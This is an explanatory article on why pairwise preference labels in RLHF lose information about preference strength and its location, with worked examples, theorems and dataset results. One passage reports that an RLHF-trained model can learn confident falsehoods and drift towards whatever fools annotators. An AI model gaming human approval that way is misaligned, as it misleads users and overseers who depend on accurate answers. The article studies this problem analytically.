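# Structural limits of preference feedback in RLHF

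## How a reader's reaction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate highly. Developers apply it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text from the web. A pre-trained model can produce many answers to the same question, and nothing in its training favours the ones a user would want. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "helpful" or "tactful", so RLHF uses people's judgments of sample answers instead.

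The method in its present form dates to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to judge the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

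An annotator, a person who judges model answers to produce training data, reads two complete answers to the same question and picks one. The resulting preference label records only that choice, and the rest of the process depends on it. Critics argue that this discards too much of the annotator's reaction. Whether they are right depends partly on how later steps use the label.

### Collecting the labels

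Developers ask annotators to compare responses because the alternatives are harder. Writing an ideal answer from scratch is slow, and scoring one out of a hundred requires a scale that nobody has. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an evaluator cannot give a paragraph a meaningful number but can reliably tell which of two responses is better.

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord who has stopped replying. The policy, which is the language model in training, produces two answers. Answer A is about 120 tokens long, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. It opens with sympathy and then gives sound advice: write a formal letter, ask for a list of deductions, and gather photographs of the flat. It also includes the sentence "The landlord must pay within ten days." This sentence, eight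 tokens long with the full stop, is false because the law where the tenant lives allows thirty days. Answer B gives the right deadline and the same steps in a few curt sentences.

The annotator chooses A. Here is what she felt and noticed on the way to that choice:

- The first sentence of A pleased her, and she read the rest in a good mood.
- The letter and the photographs struck her as useful.
- Ten days seemed short. She hesitated over it and did not look it up.
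- B looked accurate and read like a parking notice.
- She preferred A by a narrow margin, and on another day she might have gone the other way.
- She had a vague sense that a kind answer was the one she ought to like.

And here is what the dataset stores:

- $x$, the tenant's question
- $y_w$, the full text of A, in the field for the chosen answer
- $y_l$, the full text of B, in the field for the rejected answer

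The order of the last two fields is all that remains of her reaction. It amounts to one bit.

Some annotation tools ask how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, but training may never use that information. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers reduced those grades to a binary choice before they trained the reward model. This seems to be the norm. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on chosen-and-rejected pairs and keeps any ratings separate.

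### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a second network, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers fit it to the labels with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores produce choices. The chance that an annotator chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

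If A and B have equal scores, the chance is 50%. A gap of about 0.41 in A's favour makes it 60%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising this loss over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the tenant's pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when A leads by 2, and 1.31 when A trails by 1. A single label for A therefore always pushes the gap further in A's favor, whether the annotator loved A or barely preferred it. Labels for the other answer limit the gap. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, the loss on those 100 labels is smallest at a gap of $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41. The size of the gap thus depends on how often people choose an answer, and how much they liked it matters only insofar as it changes how often they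 choose it.

Only differences between scores have meaning here. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A label therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good. If both answers to the tenant had given a false deadline, the annotator would still have picked one, and the row in the dataset would have looked the same. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and that training on a pair in which both are wrong can still be useful.

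The reward model is usually a pre-trained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. In a reward model built from Meta's LLaMA 7B, this layer takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the question and answer and reduces them to one. That number has to reflect the answer's warmth, accuracy, length and tone together.

### Training the policy

The developers can now dispense with the annotator. They have the policy write answers to new questions, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues had comparison data for about 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The formal objective is

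$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which it started. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty exists because the reward model is trustworthy only on text like the text the annotators compared. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without such a penalty language models often learn to produce nonsense. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

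The penalty weight $\beta$ also affects how much a weak preference matters. The policy that maximises the objective exactly multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Take the 60–40 preference for A, a reward gap of 0.41, and suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes A one and a half times as often as B, which matches the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A about 58 times as often. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum but move in the same direction, so strong optimisation can turn a narrow majority into near-uniform behaviour, including errors such as the false deadline.

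A popular shortcut skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from that same exact solution and solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the extra term cancels, and the policy can be fitted to the labels directly:

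$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO simplifies the training that follows labelling, but it uses the same preference data as training a reward model and then running PPO, so it adds no information to the labels.

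### What the critics claim

Critics call preference labels sparse, discrete and coarse-grained, three terms that are easy to confuse. A signal is sparse when there is little of it compared with what the model has to learn, such as one label for the 120 tokens of answer A, or comparisons on 33,000 prompts for all of human taste. It is discrete when it can take only a few separate values, such as "A" or "B" with nothing in between. It is coarse-grained when it applies to a large unit, here a complete answer, rather than to the individual sentences.

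Sparsity, discreteness and coarse grain are separate defects, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. Collecting ten million comparisons instead of 33,000 would make the feedback far less sparse, but each comparison would be just as discrete and coarse-grained. A slider under each answer would make the feedback continuous but no less coarse-grained. A tick or a cross beside every sentence would make it finer-grained, so the annotator could mark the ten-day deadline, but the feedback would still be discrete.

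The larger argument, that preference labels are too poor a basis for training, likewise breaks into claims that stand or fall separately.

One objection, from Casper and colleagues, is that comparisons give no precise information about how strong a preference is. In their example, an evaluator always scores one type of action 1. The evaluator scores another type 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks its value and scores it 0 on the other 60%. The second type averages 4 but loses 60% of the comparisons, so training on comparisons favours the first. Theorists have since proved impossibility results about learning from purely ordinal feedback, which shows which answer is better but not by how much.

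One claim is that the label does not show which part of the answer earned it. In the tenant's case, the false deadline gets credit along with the sympathy. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues proposed finer-grained feedback in 2023 to address this problem. Lambert lists their approach among the alternatives that offer a richer signal but developers seldom use extensively.

A newer claim is that preference labels omit how an annotator's reaction changes as she reads. She might like the opening of an answer and hesitate at a deadline it mentions, but the label records only her final reaction. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording annotators' brain activity while they evaluate an answer, and using eye tracking to match the signals to segments of the text. The paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the method.

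Annotators also disagree with each other and with researchers. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% across three early RLHF projects. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates qualify the claim that people can "reliably" pick the better answer. Standard reward modelling treats the differences as noise around a single shared preference, and where preferences do differ, the majority wins. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Lambert adds that one person's preferences can also change during and after labelling.

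The last claim is that annotators share biases that have little to do with quality, and the reward model learns them. Lambert mentions preferences for long answers, certain formatting, agreement and flattery, as well as "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Prefix bias could favour Answer A, which opens with a sympathetic sentence. Casper and colleagues describe a more serious version of the problem. The reward model imitates approval, and people can approve of answers that don't benefit them, so training will favour a confident false statement whenever annotators fail to catch it.

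A richer record would help with some of these claims but not others. The annotator had information about the strength, location and timing of her reaction that the dataset lacks, and a better instrument might capture it. It would not correct her bias, because an exact recording of her pleasure at A's opening line would reproduce her error in more detail. Recording her hesitation over the ten days would help only in part. The hesitation is real evidence that something was wrong with that sentence, but she did not know the law, so no measurement of her reaction can supply the number thirty.

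### Which problems RLHF could fix

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into two kinds. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They classify 10 of the 23 problems on their list as fundamental. Developers can ease these problems but not remove them, so Casper and colleagues advise avoiding RLHF where the problems matter or adding other safeguards.

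The authors class harmful opinions among annotators as a tractable problem, because developers can select and train annotators better. The fact that annotators can be misled is a fundamental problem, because human error cannot be fully eliminated, especially when optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever fools people. Disagreement is also classed as fundamental, though the authors concede in an appendix that the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function applies to AI alignment in general. They describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft.

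The entry that bears most directly on preference labels is a fundamental "tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types". Comparisons are cheap and contain little. Everything that contains more asks more of the annotator, or of the people who have to interpret what she gives them. In the tenant's case the options that Casper and colleagues discuss would look like this:

| Feedback from the annotator | What the developers gain | What they pay |
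|---|---|---|
| A choice between A and B | Which answer she preferred | Least effort, but no precise measure of strength |
| A score for each answer | How good each one seemed to her | More mental effort, uneven use of the scale, sensitivity to the order of the answers |
| A slider between A and B | How far she preferred A | A more elaborate model of how each annotator responds |
| A corrected version of A | A repaired text, if she knows the law | High effort, and dependence on her skill |
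| A written comment | Her reasons | Imprecise and culturally variable language that is hard to turn into a score |

They call this tradeoff fundamental because richer annotations require more effort. That is hard to dispute as a description of practice, but the cost of richer annotations can change. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* estimates that scalp electrodes would add only marginally to the cost of an annotation session, though it does not test this.

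RLHF can use feedback other than binary labels. Casper and colleagues define it as collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it and optimising a policy against that model. Sliders, scores and corrections can all fit this definition. Choosing between two responses is the most common form of feedback because it is convenient.

Some researchers would rather drop the single score as well. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes reducing feedback to one number as a habit from when reinforcement learning algorithms could use nothing else. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a verbal judgment they preserve, from training on full written critiques to preference training, which keeps only a single number. The survey also reports that a model trained on critiques may learn to obey them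 even when they are wrong. For example, the tenant's annotator could have written "lovely, and so clear about the deadline".

### Human labels in 2026

RLHF is no longer the only method used in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Human labels are expensive, and much recent work tries to do without them. One substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers, sometimes guided by a list of written principles. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison that found alignment quality similar to that of RLHF. AI feedback avoids the cost of human labels but usually keeps their format. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) explains that the judging models are meant to predict the preference a human evaluator would have expressed. A model's choice between A and B provides a single bit, just as an annotator's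 does, so the objections about strength and location apply to AI feedback as well.

The other substitute is a reward from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. This works only where someone can supply the right answer or write the test. Developers still use human preferences for the rest. According to Lambert, they do so when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. For the tenant's question, a program could check the deadline against the statute, but a reader would have to judge the tone of the answer.

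It is hard to establish how much the leading models still depend on human labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, but the laboratory statements it cites are old, and one is about Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024. Lambert says that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown. The prices companies pay suggest that they still find human data worth buying. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around half a million dollars, with data delivered over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

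Very little of this material is public. As of 2026, by Lambert's count, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a laboratory's instructions to its annotators with the resulting labels, or the labels with the finished model's behaviour. Researchers measuring what information a preference label loses have to use public datasets and laboratories' disclosures from earlier years, and they can only infer how far their findings apply to commercial data.

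## The loss of preference strength in a choice between two answers

An annotator who narrowly prefers answer A to answer B gives the same label she would give if B were a page of gibberish. Developers can try to infer the strength of a preference from a large number of labels, or they can ask annotators for it directly.

### The information in one label

In information theory, a message carries more information the harder it is to predict. If an annotator chooses A with probability $p$, her label carries on average

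$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$, when the choice could go either way, and falls as the choice becomes predictable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.5 in A's favour means that 62% of annotators choose A, and each label carries about 0.96 bits. A gap of 3 means that 95% choose A, and each label carries about 0.28 bits. The stronger the preference, the less anyone learns from one more label.

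A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, which is enough to record which answer the annotator preferred but not by how much. A six-step scale, with three steps for each answer, could carry up to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits if annotators used all the steps equally often and meant the same thing by them.

### Recovering strength from many choices

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the more strongly people prefer one answer to another, the more consistently they choose it. With enough labels on one pair, the share of annotators who choose answer A therefore shows how strong the preference is.

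A single label gives this method almost no information about the size of the gap. A choice of A is quite likely whether the gap is 0.5 or 3, and seeing one favours the larger gap by a factor of only 1.5. Twenty labels on the same pair would be much more informative. All twenty annotators would choose A 38% of the time if the gap were 3, but less than 0.01% of the time if it were 0.5. However, real preference datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

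Reward models can infer preference strength by pooling labels from many comparisons. A network tends to give similar scores to similar answers, so it can learn from pairs that have something in common. Suppose annotators prefer answers with correct deadlines to answers with false ones in 95 of 100 legal questions, and answers with warm openings to answers with curt ones in 62 of 100. The network can learn a large score gap for deadlines and a small one for warmth, even though no pair has more than one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes standard RLHF as relying entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn preference strength.

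Pooling recovers preference strength only if the chance that a person chooses the worse answer depends only on the score gap. The developers also have to know in advance the curve relating that chance to the gap, and the curve has to be the same for legal questions, poems and spelling.

How often annotators choose one answer over another depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives sound medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same large score gap. The opposite failure could occur with the tenant's deadline, where annotators who don't know the law might split evenly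 between ten days and thirty, which would make a serious error look trivial.

The shape of the curve matters too, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. The standard formula compares the exponentials of two scores. An equally legitimate version compares the utilities themselves:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{u(A)}{u(A) + u(B)}$$

Suppose 75% of annotators choose A over B. The standard formula gives a gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1, between the two answers. The linear version implies only that A is worth three times as much as B, which could mean 0.9 against 0.3 or 0.03 against 0.01. The difference in value is 30 times larger in the first case, but 75% of annotators choose A in both. Zhao and colleagues add that in most cases nobody can verify which version describes real annotators.

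### Two prompts with one win each

Suppose a developer must choose between two trained models that behave identically on all but two prompts. On the tenant's prompt, the accurate model gives the correct thirty-day deadline and the polished model gives the false ten-day one. On a request to tidy up a party invitation, both models do well, but the polished model's wording is slightly better. This time the annotators know the law and make no mistakes. They choose the accurate model's answer about the deposit and the polished model's invitation, so each model has one win.

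Most people would want the accurate model, but the labels don't support that choice over the other one. Here are two developers with different priorities:

| | Value of the correct deadline | Value of the better invitation | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal advice service | 10 | 1 | Accurate, by 9 |
| A stationery company | 1 | 10 | Polished, by 9 |

The two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so perfect annotators working for either of them would return the same two labels. Given the same labels, a training algorithm must produce the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. More labels would not help, because they would also be the same for both developers.

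This is essentially how Whitfill and Slocum prove their impossibility theorem. Under the theorem, no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every possible set of models. They take the preference to be the developer's own, so the problem arises even when nobody disagrees about any answer.

The theorem applies only when there is a trade-off between prompts. If a third model gave the right deadline and wrote the better invitation, the labels would be enough to find it, since it would match the winner on every prompt. To see whether training involves such trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with, as one would expect if training improved answers to some prompts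 at the expense of others. However, a higher loss on a pair does not prove that the model's answers to that prompt got worse.

The theorem also assumes that an annotator always gives the same pair the same label. If annotators instead made errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the serious mistake and the small improvement would produce different choice frequencies, and enough labels would distinguish the two developers. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on the objections to inferring preference strength from choice frequencies.

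The theorem is also about guarantees, so an algorithm that cannot always find the best model may still find it most of the time. A developer could break the tie by hand, for instance by counting every legal prompt ten times, but the information about strength would then come from the developer rather than the labels.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for a sum of money: the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 does not mean five times as good as 1 out of 5. The reward model then learns score gaps that match the sums:

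$$\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the amount an annotator would pay to move from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$. In the two-prompt example, if the annotator would pay $10 for the correct deadline and $1 for the better invitation, the procedure would favour the accurate model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this procedure finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

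They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and from an Anthropic dataset. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a full answer about data structures. The difference between two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. The annotators reported that naming a sum made each item take roughly 6–10% longer.

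The dataset has obvious weaknesses. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, supplied the valuations without paying any money, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Some of the amounts are relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. Only one person annotated each training item, so an individual's odd valuations cannot be averaged out. On a small separate set, agreement between annotators was about 67%, within the range that Casper and colleagues report for ordinary comparisons.

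Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model uses a logistic distribution for the error in a single comparison and does not predict how strengths vary between pairs.

Cardinal DPO is a version of DPO trained to fit the amounts instead of the choices. Its most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model was better overall. Cardinal DPO matched the person's choice in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods differed, cardinal DPO matched the person's choice 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Knowing the strength of preferences clearly helped, but ordinary labels already led to the right model in most cases.

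In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact strengths, cardinal DPO did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. Human judgments are much noisier than that. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on their real data, the differences were smaller:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as the annotator ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
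| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, cardinal DPO gained on the pairs that mattered more and lost ground on style. But the results have no error bars, and both methods ranked the unweighted pairs only slightly better than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which is about ten more wins on a benchmark of 500 prompts. The figures also depend heavily on $\beta$, the weight that keeps the policy near its starting point. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO led by 65% to 50% on unweighted pairs, and at $\beta = 0.25$, both methods scored 34%.

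### Unlimited and error-free comparisons

Zhao and colleagues examine how large the loss can become when a model has many ways of answering. They give the developers every practical advantage: unlimited comparisons, no annotator errors, unlimited computing power, and new labels on demand during training. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- Post-training adds no new abilities. The pre-trained model contains a fixed set of "circuits", or ways of answering, and post-training only learns which to use for which query.
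- The model cannot tell every query apart, so it has to treat many different queries alike.
- Every answer has a numerical utility, and the goal is the highest average utility.
- The annotator sees the answers that two circuits give to the same query and always picks the one with the higher utility.

The assumption of fixed circuits is a simplification. Zhao and colleagues support the assumption by citing findings that reasoning behaviours already exist in pre-trained models and that training on a single example can bring large improvements.

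One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has three queries that the model cannot distinguish. It must therefore choose one strategy for all of them:

| | Direct | Specialist | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2.0 | 1.0 | **2.6** |
| Borda points | **4** | 2 | 3 |

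The cautious strategy has the highest total but doesn't come first on any query. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. This rule selects the direct strategy.

A better voting rule cannot fix this. If the cautious strategy scored 0.1 on query 3 instead of 0.8, it would still come second there, so every ranking in the table would stay the same. But its total would drop to 1.9, and the direct strategy would actually be best. No algorithm given only the rankings can distinguish these two cases.

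Zhao and colleagues extend this to any pre-trained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons. They treat queries as voters, circuits as candidates, and groups of queries that the model treats alike as electoral districts. For a model with $m$ circuits, there is always some objective for which

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best available model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}} \;\geq\; \Omega(\sqrt{m})$$

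The symbol $\Omega$ means that the ratio grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. If annotator errors follow the linear version of the Bradley–Terry model, the bound grows in proportion to $m$. Earlier theorists showed that preference data can be sufficient when errors follow the standard exponential version, so a developer who trusts that version can avoid this limit.

These are worst cases. The theorem shows that a bad objective exists for every model, but not that the objectives developers care about are bad. To show the latter, Zhao and colleagues turn to reasoning.

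### Why reasoning strategies might suffer most

A model that reasons step by step often backtracks to check or change an earlier step. This wastes time on an easy problem but can lead to the right answer on a hard one, much like the cautious strategy in the table. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, served no purpose. They infer that the model backtracks often because it cannot tell in advance when backtracking will help. An annotator who compares answers one pair at a time will tend to see the wasted effort.

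One test used 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. It did so both with the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues had given their contractors and with a brief request to pick the better response.

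The experiment supports only part of the argument. No people took part, and nobody trained a model on the labels. Both answers in each pair were correct, so the test left out every case in which backtracking had turned a wrong answer into a right one. An annotator who saw only the final answers would have no backtracking to penalise.

The argument matters most for tasks whose answers no program can check. Zhao and colleagues name research reports, trip planning and creative writing.

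They suggest several ways to reduce this loss. Annotators could declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the table, the cautious strategy would then tie with the direct one on queries 1 and 2 and beat it on query 3. Developers could tell annotators to reward backtracking, but only if the developers already know they want it. The most promising option is to add a few numerical judgments, such as flags on especially poor answers. A result from voting theory shows that a number of such judgments proportional to $\log^2 m$ keeps the loss below a constant factor, however many circuits the model has.

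### Ratings compared with choices

If a little cardinal feedback helps this much, there is an obvious case for collecting ratings. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, objects, as Casper and colleagues do, that annotators use the scale unevenly and are sensitive to order. It adds that annotators drift towards the middle of the scale.

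*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Agreement on which answer was better and by how much was only moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs whose judgments varied widely or averaged out to a tie. This raised kappa to 0.878, so much of the final consistency comes from discarding disagreement.

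Strength still improved the reward models. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a standard Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised the score to 92.7. A model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. These gains probably understate the value of strength, since RewardBench checks only which answer gets the higher score, not whether the gap between the two scores is accurate.

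Ratings also lose information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale cannot record small differences that a direct comparison reveals.

Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their separate ratings favored the second answer in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. The two gaps are similar, and stronger models may have produced more of the second answers, so these figures are not clear evidence for the objection that ratings are more sensitive to presentation order than choices.

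Inconsistent use of the scale is clearer in the larger dataset that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes. Annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts, whose answers differed less. A developer who pools the two groups cannot assume that "better" means the same thing in both.

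Kaufmann and colleagues infer preference strength from how long an annotator takes to choose, instead of asking for it, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce larger score gaps for the faster ones. In synthetic tests, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. Those tests used simulated response times, so they show that the method can use such a signal, but not that real annotators' response times track preference strength as closely.

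### Whether binary choices already contain enough

The 2026 survey also offers evidence against the claim that binary choices lose too much information. It uses HelpSteer3 data to measure how well different kinds of feedback from one annotator predict the majority preference for the same pair. The annotator's binary choice provides most of the available information. Adding the strength score improves the prediction a little, and adding the written comments improves it a little more.

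The test is partly circular because the majority preference is a count of binary choices that includes the annotator's own. If three annotators flipped coins, any one of them would match the majority 75% of the time, because the other two outvote her only if they both disagree with her. Her coin flip would appear to carry 0.19 bits of information about the majority preference, even though none of the annotators has a preference. Wang and colleagues had also removed outlying judgments and high-disagreement pairs from HelpSteer3, so each remaining judgment predicts the majority better.

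Even without the overlap, the target would be wrong for this dispute because it records which answer won but not by how much. Preference strength can therefore help only by making the winner easier to predict. In the two-prompt example, the binary labels predict the majority perfectly on both prompts, but the developer still can't use them to choose a model.

Another analysis in the survey's appendix measured how much annotators' written reasons add to the binary choice in predicting preference strength, meaning the size of the score. The reasons added about 0.89 bits of information, which fell to about zero when they were shuffled among annotators. Some reasons may only restate the score in words such as "slightly better", but the result shows that the scores contain a good deal of information that the choices lack. The survey cautions that how informative feedback is depends on the objective.

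A fairer test would predict a judgment that isn't calculated from the labels. Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt experiment comes closer to this, because participants separately reported which model they preferred overall. Adding preference strength raised the success rate in that experiment from 83% to 90%.

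## One label for a whole answer and the problem of locating its cause

Even if the tenant's annotator had recorded how strongly she preferred answer A, the developers still wouldn't know what she liked about it. Researchers call the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its reward "credit assignment". It is difficult here because the reward is sparse, with only one score for all 120 tokens of A.

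Liu, Shi and Sun describe how many RLHF methods treat the user's question as the situation and the complete answer as a single action. In that description, the answer has no parts to credit, so the problem of locating a label's cause doesn't arise. But the policy still writes one token at a time, and training has to adjust each token's probability.

### The same reward for every token

PPO and similar algorithms build on the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights so as to raise the expected reward $J$. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it is

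$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score of the policy's answers to the same question. Each $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes one token more likely. The formula adds these directions because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The reward arrives once, at the end, and scales every token's gradient by the same number.

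Suppose A scores 1.0 above the baseline. Training then raises the probability of all 120 tokens with a weight of 1.0, including the eight in the false sentence "The landlord must pay within ten days." This happens even if the reward model penalizes false deadlines. It might add 1.5 for A's warmth and advice and subtract 0.5 for the deadline, but the total is still 1.0, so the policy becomes more likely to write the false sentence. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the same difficulty in models that write database queries, where the penalty for an error spreads over the whole response and other rewards can outweigh it.

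Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts. The gradient with respect to a token's own output value is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave it. If the policy gave "landlord" a probability of 0.99 and "ten" a probability of 0.4, the gradient for "ten" is 60 times as large. Training can therefore change a factual detail to which the policy gave a lower probability much more than the routine words around it.

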